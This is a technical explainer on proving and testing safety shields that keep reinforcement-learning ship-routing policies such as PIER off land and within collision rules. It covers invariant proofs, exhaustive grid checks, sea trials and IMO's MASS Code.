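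An operator with a 48-hour forecast can choose between the wave-avoiding A* planner, which had 61% less wave exposure, and PIER, which had a higher arrival rate (93% against 77%). The test didn't include PIER without its shield, so it can't show how much of PIER's result is due to the shield.

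## Proving that a shield holds

A shield against grounding holds if, from every permitted starting state, the ship never enters forbidden water and the shield always has an action to allow, whatever the policy proposes and however the ship drifts within the assumed limits. Simulated voyages can't prove this because they cover only some of the possible starting states, proposals and currents.

Most such proofs work by induction. The designer picks a set of states $I$, called an *invariant*, and shows three things:

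1. No state in $I$ lies in forbidden water.
2. In every state in $I$, the shield allows at least one action.
3. Every action that the shield allows there keeps the ship in open water throughout the step and ends in $I$, wherever the ship drifts.

By induction, a ship that starts in $I$ stays in $I$ for the whole voyage. The safe set is the largest invariant, so the algorithm that computes it also provides $I$. The result is still worth checking separately, because the program that checks a set can be much simpler than the one that builds it.

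### Why nobody has to verify the neural network

The three conditions cover every action that the shield would allow, so they hold whether the policy network is well trained, untrained or faulty.

Verifying the network itself is much harder. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for a small aquatic drone. An engineer defines a situation near the coastline by choosing a range for each sensor reading, and states that the drone must never move left there. A program then passes those ranges through the network layer by layer to check whether any input within them could produce the forbidden move. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, and the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The result covers only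 that one situation, and because it is a yes or no, it doesn't distinguish a network with one bad input from a network with thousands.

PIER's network has 15 inputs, and dividing each into just ten ranges gives 10¹⁵ combinations to verify. This verification would have to be repeated each time the network was retrained, whereas a proof about the shield remains valid. Bora and colleagues report that training takes about a minute for each month of data, and they expect operators to retrain as new data arrive.

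### Checking every case on a routing grid

On a grid, a computer can test every combination of cell, heading and action. PIER's grid has 85 × 185 = 15,725 cells. With 24 headings, 15° apart, that makes 377,400 states, and with 21 actions per state, 7,925,400 cases. At ten microseconds per case, the check takes about 80 seconds, or less if the program skips cells on land.

For each action that the shield allows, the program computes the water the ship could cross and the states it could end up in. It records a failure if any of that water is forbidden or any end state lies outside $I$. It also records a failure for each state in which the shield allows no action. If it records no failures, the claim is true of the model.

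For the seven-cell map with the closed bay, such a check covers 28 states with three moves each, or 84 cases. A shield that checks only the next cell passes the test for forbidden water but fails in cell B5 heading east, where it has no move to allow. Simulated voyages that never entered the bay would miss this failure.

PIER's figure of 7.9 million cases assumes 24 exact headings and leaves out the weather. The simulated voyages start with headings that vary by up to 15° either way, and later turns are all multiples of 15°, so a ship that starts on 097° can turn to 112° or 082° but never to 090°. Checking only 24 exact headings would miss most of the headings that ships use, so the program has to treat each heading as a sector 15° wide. With a wave limit that changes every hour, a ten-day forecast raises the total to 1.9 billion cases, or about five hours of computing.

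### Testing whole cells

The program must account for every position in a cell, because the ship may be anywhere inside it. At 30°N, a PIER cell measures 5.2 miles from west to east and 6.0 miles from north to south. If a full-speed step due east from the centre passes two miles south of a headland, a ship that takes the same step from the cell's northern edge, three miles further north, runs into the headland.

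The program should instead compute a *reachable set*, a region that contains every position the ship could occupy. For a 12-mile step due east from anywhere in the cell, with up to 2 miles of drift in any direction, that region extends 19.2 miles from the cell's western edge and grows to 10 miles wide. It touches 12 cells, in four columns and three rows, all of which must be open. A step straight along a strip of water two cells wide always fails this test.

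Smaller cells help because they reduce the uncertainty about where the step begins. With 0.01° cells, the region is 14.5 miles long and 4.6 miles wide, and nearly all of the width comes from drift.

Exact reachable sets are often too hard to compute, so the computed set may include places that the ship can't reach. Some failures are therefore false alarms. The program can remove many of these false alarms by splitting the cell into quarters and testing each one.

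### Model checking

A *model checker* is a general-purpose program for this kind of exhaustive search. The user describes the ship, the shield and the sea in a modelling language and writes the safety rule in temporal logic. The program then explores every state the ship could reach. If the rule can fail, most model checkers print a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. For the bay, that sequence would be B2, B3, B4, B5, after which the ship has no legal move.

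A probabilistic model checker computes how likely a failure is. TempestPy, the shielding library by Pranger and Könighofer, uses one, and it can also replace chance with an opponent that always picks the worst outcome. Suppose a ship sails east along the row of cells next to the shore, and at each step there is a 5% chance that a current pushes it one cell toward land. Over three steps, the risk of grounding is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If the model treats the current as an opponent, the current pushes the ship aground at the first step, so the risk is 100%. The shield would then block the eastward move in that row and allow only moves away from the shore, because a push can at worst return the ship to the same row.

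The version with an opponent fits the claim at the start of this section. It requires only a limit on how far the current can push the ship, while the probabilistic version requires an accurate estimate of how often the current pushes it.

### Proving that a safe action always exists

*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) calls a shield *proper* if it can supply a safe action in every state. The rules behind such a shield are *realizable*, meaning that the ship can obey them in every situation that might arise. This is stricter than being satisfiable, which only requires that the ship can obey them in some situation.

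For example, suppose a ship must keep at least two miles from the coast and three miles from a traffic lane further out. The ship can follow both rules where the lane is eight miles offshore, but where the lane comes within four miles of the coast, no position between the two satisfies both. The rules are satisfiable but not realizable for a ship that could enter that stretch, so the designer has to change the rules or make the shield keep the ship out.

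Kim and colleagues run this check before deploying the shield. On a finite grid, the check tests the second condition for every state. Continuous positions are harder to check because there are infinitely many, so the method uses a form of temporal logic that can handle real numbers.

The simplest example from Kim and colleagues, which they call highly simplified, is a point that moves along a line and must never go below zero. At position $x$ it takes a step $a$, and the rule requires $a \ge -1$ whenever $x < 1$. This rule is realizable, because standing still always obeys it, but it doesn't stop the point from going below zero. From $x = 0.5$, a step of −0.8 obeys the rule and ends at −0.3. So a proof that an allowed action always exists doesn't prove that the action is safe. The correct rule is $a \ge -x$, which is just as easy to obey.

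A second example forbids the point from returning to a region within a set number of steps. MariNav's ban on returning to the previous cell is a similar rule, and a realizability check would have found that the ban leaves a ship with no legal move in a one-cell inlet. For rules that depend on earlier steps, the check may never finish. Kim and colleagues prove that it does finish if the current state and action exactly determine the next values that matter to the rule. Unpredictable drift violates that condition, so a grid with a limit on drift is more practical for a ship.

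### Machine-checked proofs of control rules

A grid check covers only one map and one list of speeds, whereas an algebraic proof can cover every distance and speed. Researchers can check the proof with a *proof assistant*, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from its rules.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, begin with a train that must stop before a point $e$ on the track. The same rule works for a ship heading straight for a line it must not cross, as long as nothing else pushes the ship. At least once every $T$ seconds, the controller chooses between braking at a rate $B$ and accelerating at a rate $A$. The invariant is

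$$x + \frac{v^2}{2B} \le e$$

where $x$ is the position and $v$ the speed. It means that the ship could still stop in time by braking now. The controller may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e$$

The second and third terms are the distance covered while accelerating for $T$ seconds, and the last is the stopping distance from the higher speed.

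For example, a ship is moving at 6 m/s and can brake at 0.03 m/s² or accelerate at 0.02 m/s². Its policy chooses an action every 10 seconds. The ship needs 600 m to stop, and it may accelerate only if it is at least 702 m from the line. At 650 m, the shield makes it brake.

The proof has to show that neither choice breaks the invariant. Under braking, $x$ grows at rate $v$ and $v$ falls at rate $B$, so the left side of the invariant changes at the rate

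$$v + \frac{2v\,(-B)}{2B} = 0$$

The point where the ship would stop therefore doesn't move while it brakes. The test for acceleration ensures that the invariant still holds at the end of those $T$ seconds. The proof must also show that the invariant implies $x \le e$, which is obvious, and that the ship always has an allowed action, which it does because braking is always allowed.

Feng and colleagues use the proof assistant KeYmaera X. Software can derive a monitor from the proved rule, and the monitor tests each proposed action against the inequality. Braking is the fallback action.

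Some proofs need a trick. Under a control barrier function, a ship's distance $h$ from a limit may shrink at the rate $\gamma h$ but never reaches zero. *Hybrid Systems Verification with Isabelle/HOL* (2021) proves a fact of this kind, with $\gamma = 1$, by inventing a second quantity $y$ that grows at the rate $\gamma y/2$ and starts at a value that makes $hy^2 = 1$. The rate of change of $hy^2$ is then

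$$-\gamma h y^2 + 2hy\cdot\frac{\gamma y}{2} = 0$$

Since $hy^2$ stays at 1, $h$ can't be zero. The same paper applies its tools to a controller for an autonomous boat, modelling the boat's motion and several parts of the controller, and reasoning about the parts separately. *Towards Deductive Verification of Control Algorithms for Autonomous Marine Vehicles* (2020) is another attempt to use such proofs for marine craft.

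#### Limits that tighten as the ship learns

A fixed proof needs a worst-case value for every uncertain quantity, which can make a shield very cautious. If the designer knows only that the ship brakes at 0.02 m/s² or more, the shield has to allow 900 m for stopping from 6 m/s. Feng and colleagues' main contribution is a shield that measures these quantities during use and becomes less cautious as the estimates improve. If measurements showed that the ship brakes at 0.028 m/s² or more, the allowance would fall to 643 m.

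Measurements are noisy, so each new limit has a small chance of being wrong. The shield caps the total chance of error per run, for example at one in ten million, and assigns part of that total to each estimate. Once it has assigned the full amount, the limits no longer change. The policy may influence which measurements the shield combines, but only before it receives their values, so that it cannot select just the favourable ones. The shield never uses the same measurement in two control cycles.

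Feng and colleagues compared this shield with a fixed one and with no shield in simulation:

| Task | Score, no shield | Score, adaptive shield | Score, fixed shield | Crashes in training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on unknown, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

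Neither shield allowed a crash in any task, which agrees with the theorem, but the simulations were designed to satisfy its assumptions. On a ship, the braking rate depends on how much cargo is on board, so the crew would have to start again with cautious limits after each port.

### The collision rules as a maritime case

The most detailed proof for a learned ship policy covers encounters with other ships. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) present an action mask that makes a policy obey the COLREGs. The mask acts on acceleration and turning rate about every ten seconds, so it belongs to the layers below the voyage route.

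They began by translating the rules into temporal logic. In simplified form, the rule for a ship that must give way in a crossing is

$$G\big(\text{crossing persists} \Rightarrow F_{[0,130]}\,\text{clear turn to starboard} \,\wedge\, F_{[60,200]}\,\text{no collision course}\big)$$

$G$ means "at all times" and $F$ means "at some moment in this interval", where the interval is in seconds. A turn counts as clear if it changes the heading by at least 20°, enough for the other ship to notice.

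A *statechart*, a diagram of operating modes and the conditions for switching between them, keeps track of which rule applies. It has six modes: no encounter, holding course while the other ship gives way, three kinds of giving way (crossing, head-on and overtaking), and emergency. The mode determines the mask:

- With no encounter, the policy may choose any ordinary combination of acceleration and turning rate.
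- If the other ship has to give way, the only permitted action is to hold course and speed.
- If the policy's ship has to give way, a search tries turns in the required direction, followed by further 40-second segments, for up to 200 seconds. It keeps the turns that lead clear of the other ship, assuming that the other ship holds its course and speed.
- In an emergency, a separate controller takes over. It usually steers behind the other ship's stern, but it turns 90° if the two are nearly head-on and may accelerate if the other ship is approaching from behind.

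Krasowski and Althoff prove that the statechart matches the formal rules and that the mask permits only actions that comply with them.

#### Predicting where the other ship could be

Emergency mode starts if the policy's ship could enter the other ship's reachable set by holding its present course and speed. This set contains every position that the other ship could occupy over the next 180 seconds.

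The set of predicted positions is reliable only if no real ship can get outside it. Krasowski and Althoff assume that the other ship can accelerate by at most 0.045 m/s² in any direction. After 180 seconds, a ship that started at 5 m/s would then be within about 730 m of a point 900 m ahead of where it began. But the container ship that their policy steers can accelerate at 0.24 m/s² in the same simulation, and at 5 m/s it could reverse course in 105 seconds. A ship that did so would be about 1.3 km from that point by the end of the 180 seconds, well outside the set. Repeating the prediction as the encounter develops reduces the danger, but the assumed acceleration limit is too low for a ship like this one.

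#### Results

The table shows the results for 600 constructed encounters, averaged over ten trained policies of each type. The last column comes from 49 close encounters in recorded traffic off the US coast.

| Version | Collisions | Rule violations per run | Reached goal | Reached goal, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 3.13% | 2.65 | 86.8% | 83.1% |
| No mask, reward for obeying the rules | 2.85% | 2.24 | 90.7% | 84.7% |
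| First version, mask added after training | 0 | 0 | 44.0% | 78.3% |
| Second version, mask added after training | 0 | 0 | 47.6% | 82.4% |
| Trained with the mask | 0 | 0 | 86.3% | 78.2% |

Rewarding the policy for obeying the rules barely reduced collisions, while the mask eliminated them. Adding the mask after training cut arrivals by almost half in the constructed encounters. Krasowski and Althoff attribute this to the mask leading the policies into situations that were rare in training. In recorded traffic, arrivals fell by only two to five percentage points, probably because those encounters were easier. Even without a mask, the collision rate there was 0.41%, or two collisions in 490 runs.

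#### What the proof covers

The proof shows that no rule violations occur, but the absence of collisions is only an observation. The COLREGs require a ship in an emergency to minimise the risk but do not define how, so Krasowski and Althoff had no formal rule to verify the emergency controller against. They also left for later work whether the rules can always be satisfied. They tuned the time limits by hand, and the proof does not guarantee that the search for a turn will find one. The second condition, that an allowed action always exists, therefore remains unproven.

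Krasowski and Althoff assume that there is only one other ship, that both ships use engines, and that the policy's ship knows the other's position, heading and speed exactly. They exclude a third ship because the COLREGs can then require a ship to hold its course for one neighbour and turn away for another. They also assume open sea with no fixed obstacles or traffic lanes, so their proof does not cover land avoidance.

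Adding a land mask would not by itself extend the proof. Suppose a ship has to give way to a crossing vessel and there is a shoal close to starboard. The collision mask allows only turns to starboard, and the land mask forbids them. Each mask may always leave at least one action when used alone, but here the two together leave none. Anyone who combines them has to rank the rules and prove again that an allowed action always exists.

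### From the model to the running ship

All these proofs concern a model, so Heck and colleagues describe a classical shield's guarantee as safety within the assumed model. A real ship's safety also depends on the program, the map and the sensors.

A shield's program may not match the model that was proved correct. TempestPy needs a user-written function to convert the ship's situation into a state of the model. If that function rounds longitude to the nearest whole cell but the mask rounds down, the shield will look up the wrong column for half of all positions. Such small slips are common. The list of turning rates published by Krasowski and Althoff includes 0.06 radians per second, which is twice the ship's stated maximum and probably a misprint for 0.006. This does little harm in a paper, but the same slip in a shield's code would invalidate its predictions.

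On a grid, the best protection is to run the exhaustive check on the installed program and map file, and to judge the results with a separately written program. For algebraic rules, software that derives the monitor from the proof leaves less room for programming errors. Designers sometimes weaken the mathematics too, as Vaaler and colleagues did when they turned their filter's safety distances into soft constraints. A proof that assumes hard constraints then no longer applies.

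A proof that a shield works applies only to the map used in the proof. A proof for March's map doesn't cover April's, even if only one wreck has moved. The map can also carry over errors from the chart it was made from, or the shield can load the wrong file. The shield also depends on the position it receives. If the satellite receiver is off by three miles, the shield can work exactly as proved and still approve a course that is unsafe from the ship's actual position.

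Building the model from data doesn't close these gaps. The method in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* improved average and worst-case results in four test environments, but its guarantee holds only if the ship still behaves as it did when the data were recorded.

### Monitoring the assumptions at sea

Nobody can prove in advance that the assumptions will hold, but a *runtime monitor* can detect when some of them fail. The shield has already computed where the ship could be at the end of each step, so if the ship is anywhere else, at least one assumption was wrong.

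The monitor can detect a problem before the hour ends. In the earlier example, current, leeway and steering error could carry the ship up to 1.9 miles off its predicted position in an hour, or 0.32 miles in ten minutes. Errors of 0.1 mile in each of the two position fixes raise the largest possible difference between the predicted and measured positions to 0.52 miles. If the measured difference is 0.6 miles after ten minutes, it exceeds that limit, and the monitor can raise the alarm with 50 minutes of the step left.

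Other assumptions need other comparisons:

| Assumption | What the monitor compares |
|---|---|
| The chart's depths are right | Echo sounder reading with charted depth plus tide |
| The satellite position is right | Satellite fix with radar distances to charted landmarks |
| Other ships manoeuvre within the assumed limits | Radar tracks with the predicted sets |
| The map is the one that passed the check | A digital fingerprint of the file with the one on record |

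A missing or changed map file should stop the shield from starting. The other failures happen under way, and the response has to be safe without the assumption that has just failed. If the drift is stronger than expected, the shield can recompute the safe set with a higher limit and hand over to the crew if the ship is no longer in it. The ship is more likely to be in the recomputed set if the alarm comes early. A designer could compute the original safe set for 2 miles of drift an hour but set the alarm at 1.5, so that the proof still applies when the alarm sounds.

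Another approach is to start with worst-case assumptions and relax them only when the evidence allows. In Feng and colleagues' aircraft task, the shield treats the other aircraft as hostile until its movements show that it is following the avoidance rules, and only then permits gentler manoeuvres. A ship's shield could treat an approaching vessel the same way.

Some failures give no warning that a monitor could use. An echo sounder measures the depth of water beneath the ship, so if an uncharted pinnacle rises steeply from a seabed 30 m deep, the reading may stay normal until the bow strikes it.

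## Testing a shield in simulation and at sea

A proof covers only a model of the ship and the sea, so someone still has to test the program that runs on board. Testing can reveal errors in the program and in the assumptions behind it. If the testers record failures, it can also establish an upper limit on how often the shield fails.

### What a test has to record

For each simulated voyage, the log should contain at least four things:

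| Entry | Reason |
|---|---|
| Every entry into forbidden water, including between hourly positions | This is the direct evidence on land avoidance |
| Closest approach to land | A ship that cleared the rocks by 50 metres had a very different voyage from one that cleared them by five miles |
| Every intervention, with the proposed action and the one carried out | A shield that never had to intervene has hardly been tested |
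| Every state with no safe action | The ship was in a dead end, even if it later got out by luck |

Bora and colleagues report arrivals, time, fuel and wave exposure for PIER's 840 voyages, but not how often ships crossed land. Their results don't test PIER's land-avoidance guarantee, because a voyage that crossed land between hourly positions could still count as an arrival.

PIER's monthly arrival rates imply that 105 of its 140 failed voyages were between Port Arthur and Mobile, the route where the grid left the least room. Those ships may have run out of time, run out of safe actions or ended up on land. The paper doesn't separate these outcomes, so a failed voyage isn't evidence of a grounding.

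### How much 840 clean voyages would prove

Even a perfect log would support only a modest claim. If the true failure rate is $p$ per voyage, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent voyages is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 840 voyages without a land entry, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.36%. Bora and colleagues estimate that about 18,264 voyages a year in the Gulf could use PIER. At a failure rate of 0.36%, about 65 of them would run aground. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 voyages without a land entry.

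A failure rate estimated from only a few failures is also imprecise. The filter that Vaaler and colleagues tested had three collisions in 300 runs with real terrain and traffic, a rate of 1%, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

If a test reveals a bug, the programmers will fix it and run the same voyages again. A clean second run shows that they fixed that bug, but the 3/n bound requires testing on new voyages, because they have now adjusted the program to the old ones.

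#### Repeated routes and shared weather

The formula also assumes that the voyages are independent, but PIER's are not. The 840 voyages form 84 groups of ten, one group for each combination of route and month. The ships in a group started within 0.05° (3 nautical miles north to south) of the same point, so they mostly passed the same headlands, and a storm that hit one may well have hit others.

A standard correction divides the number of voyages by $1 + (m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of voyages in each group and $r$ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. The table shows the result for 840 voyages without a failure.

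| Assumption | Equivalent independent voyages | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All voyages are independent | 840 | 0.36% |
| Correlation of 0.5 within each route and month | 153 | 1.9% |
| Voyages in the same route and month always have the same outcome | 84 | 3.5% |
| Voyages on the same route always have the same outcome | 7 | 35% |

The last row is the most accurate for map errors, such as a missing island. Land doesn't move, so sailing a route in twelve different months tests the same coast twelve times. The 35% is then a bound on the share of routes with such an error.

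Weather varies more between months, but PIER's training and test voyages both used data from 2023. A stronger test would use thousands of different start and end points, and weather from other years. Computing time is no obstacle to running more voyages, because PIER's policy takes under a millisecond per decision and would need less than two days to make its decisions for three million voyages. Independent weather is harder to get, because each year of records contains a limited number of storms.

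### Tests aimed at the shield

A shield may rarely need to intervene on ordinary voyages, so testers should replace the routing policy with one designed to run the ship aground.

The simplest policy for testing a shield always steers for the nearest land. The shield blocks that action and the fallback action takes the ship elsewhere, so this policy mainly tests the fallback rule. A harsher policy picks, from the actions the shield would allow, the one that ends closest to land. If the shield ever allows an unsafe action, this policy is much more likely to find it.

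The voyages should start beside coasts, in channels and inside inlets, on every heading. If the designer has computed a safe set, the best starting points are on its edge, where one wrong approval can make grounding unavoidable. Testers should also start some voyages outside the safe set, such as with a ship already heading up an inlet too narrow to turn in. The shield should raise an alarm immediately in those runs, so testers should count them separately.

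#### Judging the voyage with a different map

The program that checks whether a ship hit land must not use the shield's land mask. If that mask omits a barrier island, the program will also treat the island as water and won't record a failure when the ship sails over it.

The judge should instead compare the ship's whole track with the chart's vector coastline and depth contours, which are lines and polygons rather than cells. Precioso and colleagues checked their planned routes against coastlines in this way. Testers can also compare the two maps directly, without simulating a ship, by listing every open cell that contains land or too-shallow water. PIER's grid is small enough to check completely.

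#### Adding faults

The shield should also face the errors it will meet at sea. For each fault, the testers need to write down the correct result beforehand:

| Fault | How to add it | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong position | Shift the reported position 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 miles away from the nearest land, so that the ship seems to have more room | No grounding up to the position error that the margin covers |
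| Old chart | Give the shield last year's map and judge the voyage on this year's | The shield refuses to start if the newer map is on record |
| Added current | Push the ship toward land at 0.5 to 3 knots | No grounding up to the assumed limit, and an alarm above it |
| Delayed computation | Keep the old heading for 1, 5 or 15 minutes after each decision is due | No grounding up to the delay the design allows |

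At 12 knots, the ship travels 0.2, 1 and 3 miles during those delays. PIER's decisions are too fast to cause them, but a computer crash and restart could.

Testers learn more by increasing each fault until the ship runs aground than by seeing the shield pass at one setting. The shield in the earlier example allows for 2 miles of drift an hour, half of it from current. With a one-knot current toward land and the other errors at their limits, the ship should never ground. If it does, the program or the margin is wrong. With a three-knot current toward land, a ship that starts the hour 2 miles off a straight coast and sails parallel to it should ground if nobody responds to the alarm. If it doesn't, the simulator probably isn't applying the current.

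These tests are meant to find faults that ordinary voyages would take years to reveal. None of them gives a failure rate for normal service, because few ships use a policy that steers them into the coast.

### Searching for failures automatically

A tester who chooses cases by hand can miss a dangerous combination of heading, current and delay. Automated search, also called *falsification*, looks for a case that breaks a stated requirement. It needs a score for how close each voyage came to failure, so that it can move toward worse cases.

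Signal Temporal Logic, a version of temporal logic for quantities that change over time, gives each requirement a *robustness* score that is positive if the voyage satisfies it and negative if it doesn't. For the requirement "always stay at least one mile from land", the score is

$$\rho = \min_t\,\bigl(d(t) - 1\bigr)$$

where $d(t)$ is the distance from land in miles at time $t$. A voyage whose closest approach is 1.4 miles scores 0.4, and one that comes within 0.7 miles scores −0.3. If a voyage must satisfy two requirements, its score is the lower of the two. Designers therefore have to put them on a common scale, because half a mile of clearance and half an hour of delay are not equally serious.

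*Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (Torben et al., 2022) uses these scores to choose which simulations to run. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses the cases already run to estimate the score of an untested case, with a range of uncertainty around the estimate. Each new simulation updates the model, and its estimates guide the choice of the next case.

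One common rule is to run the case with the lowest plausible score. If the model predicts 0.8 ± 0.1 for one starting point and 1.5 ± 1.0 for another, the lowest plausible scores are 0.7 and 0.5, so the search runs the second even though its predicted score is higher.

This method works best when similar cases have similar scores, but with a shield, similar cases can score differently. Moving the ship 100 metres may change which actions the shield blocks and send the ship round the other side of an island. A smooth model can miss a narrow band of failures near such a change, so searches for failures in a routing shield should concentrate extra simulations where the shield's decision changes.

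#### Learning to cause a collision

*Adaptive stress testing* trains a second policy to make the system fail. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a ship with a collision-avoidance system. The second policy steers two other ships by choosing up to five waypoints for each. Its reward favours interception courses and penalises sudden changes of direction. If a run ends without a collision, the policy loses more points the farther apart the ships are.

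After ten million training steps, the attacker caused collisions in 68 of 100 traffic situations. Two versions without memory of earlier observations caused collisions in 58 and 54. The difference between 68 and 58 could be due to chance, but any of these results would give the system's designers plenty of failures to study. These figures don't estimate the collision rate in ordinary traffic, where other ships try to avoid collisions.

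The attacker doesn't need access to the system's internals. Sitorus and colleagues connect separate models of the ship's parts through their inputs and outputs, so a manufacturer can supply a working model without revealing its code. They also report that the attacker can be adapted to work against another version of the collision-avoidance system, which would help designers compare versions.

For a routing shield, the attacker could control the current, the position error and the policy's proposals, with distance from land as the score. The score should also favor likely failures over freakish ones, because designers most need to know about the likely ones. The usual way to do this is to reward each disturbance by the logarithm of its probability. For example, a ship that has lost its position fix could drift 3 miles toward the shore in one hour with a 3-knot current, or in six hours with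 a half-knot current. If hourly currents are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 knots, the six-hour drift is about three million times as likely.

A search may find no faults because it is a poor search. Testers can check for this by planting a fault, such as deleting one island from the shield's map, and seeing whether the search finds it.

### Benchmarks for autonomous ships

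The best-developed independent tests for ship autonomy concern traffic. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (October 2026) described tests at MARIN, the Maritime Research Institute Netherlands. They ran Robosys's navigation software through 55 benchmark traffic scenarios from DNV, a classification society (an organisation that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them).

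The scenarios include head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters with one or more ships, and the assessment checks whether the software returns to its mission afterwards. MARIN also ran cases with dense recorded traffic, fishing vessels and near-shore navigation. It scored the software on whether its decisions were safe, predictable and compliant with the COLREGs, but the article doesn't report the scores. MarineLink describes MARIN's Autonomy Testbed as still in development and able to validate such systems only "once mature".

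A good result on these scenarios would be weak evidence that a voyage shield works, because most of them test whether a ship avoids other ships over several minutes. A shield with half the islands missing from its map could pass every encounter in open water. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2023), at DNV, consider systems that avoid both collisions and groundings, but they too make compliance with the COLREGs central to simulation testing.

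*A Review of Ship Path Planning for Autonomous Navigation* counts grounding and entering restricted water as safety failures, along with collisions. It also finds that researchers use different ship models, scenarios and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. A benchmark for routing shields would need a shared set of charts, weather records, starting points and faults. Some of these should stay secret, because designers can tune a shield to any they have seen.

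### What IMO and classification societies require

IMO adopted its first code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July 2026 for cargo ships but is not mandatory. A working group is due to start planning a trial period in December 2026. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032.

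Under the Code, as given in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), an autonomous navigation system should not be able to use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval, which includes checking that the plan is correct. This provision is hard to apply to a policy like PIER, which never produces a plan.

An operator could run the policy forward through a forecast and give the master the resulting route to approve, but PIER would then depend on forecasts after all. Alternatively, the master could approve a corridor within which the policy may steer, since the Code lets a system follow a planned route within set limits of deviation. The shield could treat the edge of the corridor as forbidden water.

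Other provisions affect how designers build and test a shield:

| What the Code recommends | What it could mean for a shielded router |
|---|---|
| Keep records for at least 30 days, detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions | Log each proposal, the shield's response and the version of the map |
| Action to avoid grounding should not create another intolerable risk | Don't turn away from a shoal into a dead end |
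| Assess single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once | Test combinations of faults, such as a power cut that freezes the position and delays the next decision |
| Define and test fallback states for when the ship leaves its operating limits | Show that stopping, anchoring or slow steaming is safe where the ship would use it |
| Make the override simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls | Let the crew take over even if the shield's computer has crashed |
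| Re-evaluate the ship's concept of operations after software changes | Expect a review whenever the operator retrains the policy |

The last row could be a burden for an operator who retrains PIER often. If the shield's proof holds for any policy, the operator would have a good argument for a short review.

The standard in the Code's chapters on approval, system design and navigation is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". The chapters set no maximum failure rate or minimum number of test voyages. The developer agrees the detailed criteria with the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. The flag state or an organisation it recognises, usually a classification society, then issues the certificate.

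According to DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing*, classification of highly automated ships will require showing that they can carry out complex operations safely. DNV argues that real-life testing alone can't provide enough assurance. Simulation has limits too, and Glomsrud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* that assurance also needs formal evidence.

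Their approach gives each part of the system a contract. The shield's contract might guarantee that the ship stays off charted land, provided that the ship drifts no more than 2 miles an hour and its reported position is correct to within 0.1 mile. Testers then know which conditions to simulate, and the people responsible for the position system know how accurate it must be.

### Trials at sea

There appears to be no published sea trial of PIER or any other learned voyage router with a shield. The most similar trials tested other kinds of systems.

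MarineLink mentions that a Dutch project begun in 2018 led to autonomous trials in the North Sea on SeaZip 3, a 26-metre crew supply vessel. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes model-scale tests of an automatic docking controller with formal safety guarantees. Docking happens at low speed over a few metres, so these tests provide little evidence about setting an hourly course along a coast.

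A larger project began in June 2026. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* describes a study of whether a 325,000-tonne ore carrier could sail with nobody on the bridge during quiet ocean passages. The navigation company Avikus will set the technical requirements, and ABS, another classification society, will assess safety and compliance with the rules. The shipowner, Polaris Shipping, will use the ship's operating data to decide when the crew must return, allowing for their response time. Avikus's existing navigation support system has type approval from DNV, which means DNV has accepted its design, but that approval doesn't cover the unmanned bridge.

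A developer could try a shielded router under one of the MASS Code's provisional certificates. Before the full-scale test, the flag state can issue a certificate for a limited area and period, once it has accepted the results of system tests and any simulations.

Sea trials can't establish a low failure rate. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would require 3,000 voyages without a failure, which would take one ship almost 16 years of continuous sailing at PIER's average of about 46 hours per voyage. Sea trials are much better for testing the shield's assumptions, because every hour under way gives a new comparison of the ship's predicted and actual positions.

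The safest start is to run the policy and shield on board without connecting them to the steering. The crew sails the ship as usual, and the computer records what the policy and shield would have done. Since the ship follows the crew's course, this can't show where the policy's own choices would have led. But if the ship drifts 2.5 miles in an hour and the shield allows for at most 2, the developers can find the error before anyone depends on the shield.

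Once the shield can control the ship, its developers can test it against an imaginary island. They add the island to the shield's map in deep, empty water and let the policy that seeks out land steer toward it while the crew keeps watch. The currents, steering errors and computer delays are real, but there is nothing to hit. The log records how close the ship came to the island's edge, and the crew can repeat the test from another direction the same day.
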